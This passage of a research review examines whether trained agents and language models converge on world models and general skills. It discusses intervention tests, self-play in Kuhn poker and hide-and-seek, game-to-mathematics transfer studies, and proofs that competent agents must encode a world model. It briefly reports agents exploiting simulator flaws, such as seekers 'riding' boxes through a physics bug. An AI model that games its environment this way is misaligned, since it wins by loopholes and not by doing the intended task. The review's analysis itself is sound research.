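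In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of this problem. In one restricted search on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. The check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal activations, so the true rates may be higher.

A search that is too flexible can find an algorithm in a network that hasn't learned it. Researchers often test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by matching the algorithm's steps to parts of the activations and then swapping those parts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough matching can fit any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights got a perfect score on this test, even though they could not do the task at all.

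An edit that has no effect can also mislead. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Someone who tested only A would conclude that the network doesn't use it.

### The circularity objection

Researchers often use interventions to argue that an agent has a world model. They find activations that seem to encode, say, the positions of pieces on a game board, edit them to encode different positions, and check whether the agent now chooses moves that suit the new positions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that this risks circular reasoning.

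They argue that the test assumes the agent will keep acting well after someone changes its environment from outside. But an earlier proof by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The test therefore in effect assumes a causal world model, which is more than it was meant to prove.

The objection is strongest when researchers assume that the agent is competent, or choose which activations to edit by searching for an edit that produces suitable moves. If they fix the edit in advance and the agent then plays well on boards they didn't use to choose it, the result is informative because the agent could have failed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no world model or may have one that doesn't work after this kind of change.

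### Reconstruction from choices

Richens and colleagues instead work only from an agent's choices. They offer the agent pairs of goals, use its choices to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and compare the estimates with the real environment. With a probe, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. This method has no probe to train, and it works even if a developer keeps the network's weights private.

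The comparison with the real environment is essential, because it may be possible to fit some set of beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Accurate estimates show that the agent's choices contain enough information to predict its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The method can also miss knowledge when an agent understands its environment well but makes poor choices because it is bad at planning. A probe might still detect that knowledge.

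### What the convergence claim predicts

If hard tasks push models towards the same general skills, these methods should find four patterns:

- *Skills appear under unrelated training tasks*, such as predicting text and playing a board game. Two chatbots trained on much the same web pages are a poor test, because they may share a skill only because they share data. It would count against the claim if a skill appeared only in models whose training data demonstrated it directly.
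- *Skills appear later, or never, when the tasks are easy*, because shortcuts are good enough for longer. Richens and colleagues proved an extreme case: an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action without its choices containing any information about how likely its actions are to have different results. If a skill appeared equally early on easy and hard tasks, difficulty would not be what produces it.
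- *Skills transfer.* A model that learned to track pieces in one game should learn to track people in a story faster than an otherwise identical model that trained on something else. If the benefit reliably ended with the first game, what the model learned there would be narrow.
- *Different models share a mechanism.* Changing the corresponding part of each model should have the same effect on its behaviour. Similar activations are weaker evidence, since, as Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue, they don't show what the activations represent or how the rest of the network uses them. If models with equal scores relied on different internal quantities, this would count against sameness, but each could still have discovered the skill.

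Researchers also need to say in advance how hard the tasks must be and how much training is enough. Otherwise, whenever a skill fails to appear, a supporter of the claim can reply that the training wasn't hard enough.

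## Games, self-play and whether their skills transfer

A game can get harder as a model trains, because the opponent can improve too, whereas the difficulty of a training text is fixed. In self-play, a model's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so whenever it finds a better strategy, it soon has to play against that strategy.

### How self-play raises the difficulty

Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in a chip, gets one card and can bet one more chip. Suppose a program plays against a copy of itself and learns to bet only when it holds the king. The copy can then save chips by folding whenever the program bets. That lets the program win with a jack by bluffing. Once bluffs are common, the copy does better to call with a queen. Each player adapts to the other's latest strategy, so a shortcut doesn't work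 for long.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on Kuhn poker and two other games in this way. At each stage they checked, it won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%. Its progress levelled off once it found strategies that this opponent couldn't handle.

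A steady win rate of about 50% shows that the players stayed evenly matched, but not that either got better. In Kuhn poker, for example, bluffing becomes unprofitable when opponents call more often. Players then stop bluffing, and folding becomes the best response to a bet again. A program that trains only against its latest copy can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Training against many earlier versions helps because a strategy then has to work against all of them.

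The game also limits what self-play can teach. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so they have nothing more to learn from each other. Players learn whatever wins in the game as programmed, including how to exploit mistakes in the simulator.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of strategies that build on each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team got a reward for using objects.

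At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place during a preparation period when the seekers couldn't move. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

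The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything. Riding a box works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along when they aren't touching the ground, so the seekers' most surprising strategy would be useless with real boxes.

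Variety in the layout mattered as well as competition. When the researchers randomised it less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes settled for carrying boxes around as shields.

To find out whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything more general, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks. They compared these agents with others that started from random weights and others that had trained by exploring on their own, rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

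The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from random weights, even though the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek for retraining to separate them. They think the agents reused some of what they had learned about perceiving and remembering their surroundings, but not the skills themselves. Even the tasks where hide-and-seek training helped were similar to the original game, since all five used the same kinds of objects and controls.

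### XLand

A more direct way to get general skills may be to train on many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, where each task combines a simulated 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. The goals are built from simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. XLand can therefore generate an enormous number of games, some competitive and some cooperative.

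Reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of these tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. The researchers instead trained a population of agents over several generations and kept changing the tasks based on the agents' performance. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the previous one and added players for later agents to train against. The difficulty therefore came from both the choice of tasks and the opponents.

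The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This standard is easy to meet, because a player gets reward for any moment when its goal is satisfied. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any particular game. For example, it would try things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

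The agent also passed a stronger test of transfer. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task greatly improved its performance, while agents trained on it from scratch often failed completely. Still, the new tasks had the same physics and controls as the earlier training tasks, and their goals were built from the same relations.

### From games to mathematics

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can carry skills from games to tasks that look nothing like them. Liu and colleagues trained several models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

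| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step and gained 2 points or less.

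*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran the original code on Qwen3-4B-Base and found a smaller effect. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5% after self-play, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original. One mathematics test accounts for half of this gain, and the score on another test fell. The rerun used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 in the original, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

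Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins also reinforces rules that are useless elsewhere, such as that a king beats a queen. In their method, GPT-4 scores how abstract the model's reasoning is, and games with more abstract reasoning count for more in training. This raised the average to about 43%. But they instructed GPT-4 to give high marks for listing cases and calculating expected values, so the training directly rewarded a mathematical style of reasoning, and the extra gain is not simply transfer from games.

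In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images and text. They trained it to pick the best and worst moves in the video game Snake, and to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. This was not self-play, since the positions came from a separate program. The model's average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. It gained more in geometry, from 44.8% to 57.1%, and on arithmetic questions about scenes made of blocks, from 54.9% to 81.7%.

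The paper reports that the game-trained model leads MM-Eureka, which started from the same base model but was trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. This comparison is misleading because MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the base model had scored 45.6%. MM-Eureka probably failed to give its answers in the expected form. On the other geometry test, it did slightly better than the game-trained model. The large gain on block scenes isn't specific to games, since MM-Eureka reached 79.3% there.

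The Snake prompts also contained hints, written by GPT-4o, on how to think mathematically, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with the hints and 0.3 points without them, so most of this small gain may have come from practising the hints.

*GlyphBench*, a study of single-player games, has the fairest comparison between games and other training tasks. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then tested the copies on 3,100 puzzles from a collection that none had trained on. The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles, and the copies solved 63.5% after games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after programming.

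The game-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained model is small and comes from one training run for each kind of task. The mathematics-trained model did better when the limits on answer length were tighter. Training on games hardly changed the score on competition mathematics, which went from 78.6% to 78.4%, and didn't clearly improve performance on real programming tasks.

### Where the gains come from

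A model that does better at mathematics after playing games may have learned a general skill. It could also have improved because reinforcement learning changed how long it reasons, how it presents its answers or how often it uses abilities it already had.

Longer reasoning can't explain all the results. Xie and colleagues' model wrote longer answers as it trained, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues' game-trained model wrote shorter ones, averaging about 7,700 tokens instead of 12,100. Shorter answers may have helped because fewer of them ran into the length limit, with the share falling from 22.6% to 6.5%. This 16-point drop is more than twice the gain in accuracy, so the model may mainly have learned to finish in time. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced unfinished answers, so finishing in time doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

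Learning to give legal, readable moves probably explains part of the improvement in *SPIRAL*. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player that moved at random. A model that has read about tic-tac-toe should beat random moves, so the base model probably often made illegal moves or gave answers that the game program couldn't read. After self-play, it won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, only slightly more than the 57.6% won by an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

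Xie and colleagues tested whether practice with the format alone would improve the model's scores. They gave it the same Snake positions and asked for answers in the same form, but rewarded it for matching randomly chosen moves. Its average over mathematics, geometry and block scenes was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% before training and 62.3% with correct rewards. When they trained the model to imitate the correct answers instead of using rewards, its average fell to 47.2%.

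*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports similar results for artificial logic problems. Imitation taught the model to solve the problems but didn't improve its performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning did improve it, but only when the rewards depended on correct answers. Those rewards also made the model's answers longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model improved by reasoning better or only by reasoning longer. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), where models learned from moves ranked by a search program, longer reasoning alone was not enough for transfer.

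So a model needs correct feedback, not just practice with the format, to improve on other tasks. But the feedback may only make the model rely more on a method it learned in pretraining, such as working through a problem case by case. Liu and colleagues found case-by-case reasoning in 72% of their model's late games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. This is consistent with transfer from games to mathematics, but the model could also have learned the method from the many worked solutions in its pretraining data.

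Several results suggest that much of the benefit comes from abilities the models already had. Models that already reasoned well gained little. High starting scores don't explain every small gain, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest average of the five models and gained only 2 points. *Self-Play Search Distillation* raised a mathematics average from 24.1% to 36.6%, but the model's mathematics scores were already close to their maximum when its step-by-step reasoning was switched on.

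It also made little difference which game a model played. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.4 points from training on Kuhn poker alone, compared with 10.5 from training on all three games. With Feng and colleagues' method, models trained on a single game all averaged between 40% and 42%. These results could mean that different games teach the same general skill, or that any game with correct feedback is enough to bring out abilities from pretraining.

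Liu and colleagues argue that their three games taught different skills. When the models trained on one game each played each other, the poker model won 91.7% of games of Pig Dice, another game of chance, and the trading model won 1.1%. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three won about 98% of their Pig Dice games. The large difference between the poker and trading models seems to depend on the opponent, so it is weak evidence that they had different general skills.

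Reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen abilities a model already has. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracked how small models chose moves in puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often produced correct moves that had been absent before, but also more often reinforced wrong ones. The models still struggled with solutions that needed more than five further moves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute how far such gains extend to other subjects and to problems the model couldn't solve before.

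The hide-and-seek and XLand agents had no pretraining on text, so their skills must have come from the games, but researchers tested them only in the same simulated worlds. The language models transferred skills much further, from card games to algebra, but their pretraining text had already covered both. None of these experiments trains a model on games from scratch and then tests it on something unlike a game. Researchers also tested the language models mostly on mathematics, so the results don't show whether a model that learns to call a bluff gets better at understanding what people believe.

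## The proof that capable agents must encode a world model

Experiments can show that particular agents learned a skill, but not that every capable agent needs it. A *selection theorem* can show that need by proving that any system that performs well enough on a family of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Researchers have been trying to prove one for world models since at least 1970.

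### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anything that controls a system well has to model it. They thought this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain controls its owner's chances of survival.

They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is its unpredictability in bits. Suppose half of all days are cold and a thermostat chooses between a high and a low setting. On mild days the room is always at 20 degrees. On cold days the high setting gives 20 degrees and the low setting gives 17. If the thermostat picks each setting half the time on cold days, the room is at 17 degrees on a quarter of all days, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If it always picks the high setting on cold days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

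The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same. This variation is pointless, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state.

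Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. But Richens and colleagues point out that this function could be trivial, assigning the same response to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator that copied the system's state would count as a model of it. Wentworth also notes that the proof lets the regulator see that state perfectly, so it never has to work anything out. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of a model applies even to systems that don't use one.

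The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests in two other ways. Low entropy only requires a constant outcome, even a bad one, so a heater that always kept the room at 40 degrees would be optimal. Conant and Ashby also say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider them unnecessarily complex.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator, but with a much weaker definition of a model. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about the environment and updating them from what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same agent.

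Wentworth considers a regulator with a harder job. It receives some information, must store what it needs in as little memory as possible, and is given its task only later. Similarly, someone who hears a weather forecast can remember just "rain" if they will only have to decide whether to water a garden, but needs to remember more if they might also have to pack a suitcase or plan a hike. Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator's memory must hold exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the information it received.

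### What Richens and colleagues proved

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues also relies on variety, but it applies to agents that act over many steps and make mistakes. The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and each possible move has a fixed probability P. A table of these probabilities is a world model, because anyone can use it to simulate any sequence of actions.

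The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent always sees which state the environment is in.
- The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and they don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal as an input, and it doesn't choose its actions at random.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance, where d is its failure rate. For example, if d = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The failure rate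 is an upper limit on the agent's *regret*, which is how far its performance falls short of the best possible on the same task.

Given these assumptions, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

If P is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most about 0.07 at depth 101. A less reliable agent has to handle deeper goals to give the same guarantee. If d is 0.9, limiting the error to about 0.07 requires a depth of 901.

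The proof doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, so it bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world without representing it, because the world is its own best model. Many developers still train "model-free" agents, which learn to choose actions without separately learning to predict the results. If the theorem's assumptions hold, such an agent must still acquire the information in a world model to become competent at long, varied goals.

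### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot stands at a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability P = 0.3. An observer gives the robot an either-or goal. If the robot first turns left, it succeeds if at most k of its next 100 pushes open the door, and if it first turns right, it succeeds if more than k do. After each push the robot has to get back to the closed door, but it has no deadline and can reach any state from any other, so a competent robot will always get there. Its chance of success therefore depends only on P, k and its first turn.

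| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | Right |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | Left |
| 31 | 63% | 37% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 30. An observer who knows nothing about the door can find this switch by asking about different values of k, and conclude that P is between about 0.296 and 0.306. The robot has to turn before it first pushes the door, so it can't learn P by trying and must already have the information.

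A robot that sometimes fails gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.2, it may choose the worse option if that option's chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's, so it could switch at 29, 30 or 31. With a failure rate of 0.1, it would still have to switch at exactly 30. The general formula is much more cautious and allows an error of 0.048 here, because it also has to cover very unreliable agents. (Each push takes two steps and the first turn takes one, so 100 pushes correspond to a depth of 201.)

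The observer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and result. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. Each question halves the range of possible k, so the observer needs at most seven questions per combination, or 14,000 in all. That is easy for a computer, but the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states, so an environment with a million states and 5 actions would have five trillion.

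Rare events are harder to detect. If P is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be about 0.005, which is five times P. At this depth the robot gets 50 pushes, and the chance that none of them opens the door is 95%, so the robot should always bet on "at most k", even when k is zero. The same bets would be right if P were 0.01 or if the door never opened, so the robot can bet correctly without distinguishing these cases. The right bets for P = 0.001 differ from those for a door that never opens only when the robot gets at least 693 pushes, which requires a depth of 1,387.

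So an agent can do well on the goals in the proof without learning about rare events, though other goals might require it to learn about some of them. For example, an agent that has to choose between two unlikely ways of succeeding needs to know which is more likely to work, because the failure rate compares its chance of success with the best chance available.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives some of the average errors.

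| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth, but increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited knowledge. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries would be off by about 0.03.

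Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

But the experiment doesn't test the theorem's most striking consequence, that capable agents must learn a world model even if they aren't built to. The researchers built these agents to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it, so the agents had a world model from the start. The method could find that model without looking inside the agents, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on an agent trained only to choose actions.

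### Agents with only immediate goals

The error formula gives no guarantee at depth 1, because its denominator is then zero. Another method would not help, because even perfect choices about immediate results put no limits on the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues proved this by using environments in which every action has the same effect. No choice there is better than any other, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out such an environment, and so can't rule out any value of P.

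The choices can still show how the options compare. If a robot known to be optimal pushes a door when it could have pulled, pushing must be at least as likely to open it. But both chances could be very low, or both very high. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare combinations of events, such as 29 successes against 31.

### Random choices and simpler goals

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, as many trained agents do. This extension requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to turn left or right would succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance, yet the robot's choices would give no information about the door.

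Below that limit, an observer can look for the value of k at which the robot becomes more likely to turn left than right. This gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. With 100 pushes, P = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.074 instead of 0.048.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 30 successes in 100 tries" combines an enormous number of possible sequences, while a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures combines only two. If P is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%), so an optimal robot's choices between these options would show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n. The simplified method in the experiment used choices like these.

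This is an improvement, because Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) reasonably complain in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the original goals feel unnatural. Few people would train a robot to open a door at most 30 times in 100. A choice between two runs is still artificial, but a theorem with weaker requirements might apply to more agents.

### Average performance

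The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal the proof uses, so the guarantee no longer holds if the agent fails completely at one of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's average regret is low, and also allows the agent to make random choices.

The argument treats each goal as a bet on whether something will happen. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret is then

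regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If an event has an 80% chance, m is 0.3, and an agent with a regret of 0.03 can make the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. If the event has a 51% chance, an agent with the same regret can be wrong about three-quarters of the time, because betting wrong barely lowers its chance of winning. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most events whose chances aren't close to even, but its bets on the others may be unreliable.

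From many such bets, an observer can again estimate the transition probabilities. Because the assumption is only about the average, the guarantee is too, and individual estimates may be badly wrong. Deeper goals also help less than in the original theorem, where any failure rate below 1 allows an arbitrarily small error if the goals are deep enough. In Nayebi's version, the error bound always stays above the average regret.

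### Hidden states

Real agents rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds for an agent that can't see the true state, but the result is less impressive because the goals are still about true states and have no deadline. The agent needs to know P only when it makes its first choice. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know P at all. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

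Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, consider a model of the agent's observations instead. They assume that an observer can reset the environment, recreate the same history and query the agent again. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be imperfect, because small differences add only a small, bounded error. But resets are much easier to arrange in a simulator than in the real world.

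Nayebi also works with observations. Simple bets aren't enough here, because the same bets can be best in two environments where the events have different probabilities. Instead, the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, it treats the event's probability as between 60% and 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the estimates would typically be off by 5 percentage points or less.

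Nayebi's result about memory may be the most useful for agents with hidden states. Suppose two corridors look identical, but turning left leads to the exit 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The agent could tell them apart by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two is 0.375 however it bets. If such pairs made up a tenth of the tests, they would add nearly 0.04 to its average regret. An agent with lower average regret than that must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

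The same argument applies when the hidden difference is a lasting condition, such as whether food is scarce. If the condition reverses the right bet often enough, a competent agent has to track it internally. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which influence many kinds of behaviour at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

The drawback of this generality is that the tasks have become prediction questions. In Nayebi's setting with hidden states, the agent reports its bet and the environment then carries out a fixed series of actions. It is not very surprising that an agent that predicts well must contain predictions. The memory result is more informative, because it shows that what the agent currently sees can't be enough and identifies which differences in its past it has to remember.

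### A single goal

All of these results need an agent that can pursue many goals. Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer can learn from an agent with only one goal, such as maximising a particular reward. They assume that the agent is optimal and sees the true state, and that the observer starts out treating all possible tables of transition probabilities as equally likely.

If there are n states (n here is not the depth of a goal) and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information. This holds for any reward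 that isn't the same in every state.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, the most that a list of 20 choices between 5 actions can hold. The full table contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so an optimal policy for one reward reveals very little of the environment. The result also doesn't show that the agent can predict anything, because even a fixed list of actions gives an observer these 46 bits if the observer knows that the list is optimal. To get a usable world model out of an agent's choices, an observer needs an agent that handles many different goals.

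### Having a model and using it

An agent whose choices encode a world model may not use it to plan. A robot could pass the tests in the proof using only a list that gives the value of k at which to switch for each combination of state, action and result. The list is a world model by this report's definition, since anyone could use it to predict the results of the robot's actions, but the robot might consult it only when offered a bet.

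This explanation would be less plausible for an agent that was competent at all goals up to a large depth. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no realistic network could store a separate answer to each. Like the networks that saw too much text to memorise, the agent would need a more compact method. Planning with a world model is one such method, but the proof doesn't show that it is the only one.

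The theorem covers only what the tasks test. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never depend on the difference. An agent that is competent at every goal in a chess program must encode the rules of chess, but it needn't know that the pieces can fall off a table. The bets also don't settle some causal questions, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They require less than the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changed environments.

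It is also unclear how the theorem applies to a general-purpose model. A chatbot doesn't face a fixed list of states that it can always see, and its world changes over time. An observer could still ask it to bet, but good bets about doors or chess pieces wouldn't show that it meets the theorem's conditions in other areas.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that learn during a task, because it requires an agent to commit to a choice before gathering any evidence about the task. If a robot could push the door 20 times before choosing, it could do well without knowing P in advance. A model that is good at in-context learning might enter a new environment with no world model of it, build one as it goes and still perform well. The theorem would apply only once the model had learned enough to make good choices without further practice.

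The proof strengthens the claim about convergent skills because it shows that a world model is necessary for long and varied goals, not merely useful. No agent can be reliably competent at such goals without the information in a world model. The proof also means that if an environment is too complex or unpredictable for an agent to learn its probabilities, the agent can't be reliably good at long goals there, however its developers train it.

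The proof assumes an agent that is already competent, so it can't show that training will produce one or how much training that would take. Two competent agents trained in the same environment must encode nearly the same probabilities in their choices, but they could store this information in quite different forms.

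## World models found in trained networks

Researchers look inside trained networks to find out whether training produces world models. They usually choose a small world they understand completely, such as a board game, so they can compare what a network encodes with the true state of that world.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The network received only a token for each square played, such as "C4", without the rules or any sign that the squares formed a board.

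After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than 27% on an untrained one. A more flexible two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 25% wrong on the untrained one. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board, but in a form too complicated for a linear probe to read accurately.

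*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the board from a network trained on Othello games if discs are labelled by whose turn it is instead of by colour. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, and the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. The probe read 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

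To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, simply by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer.

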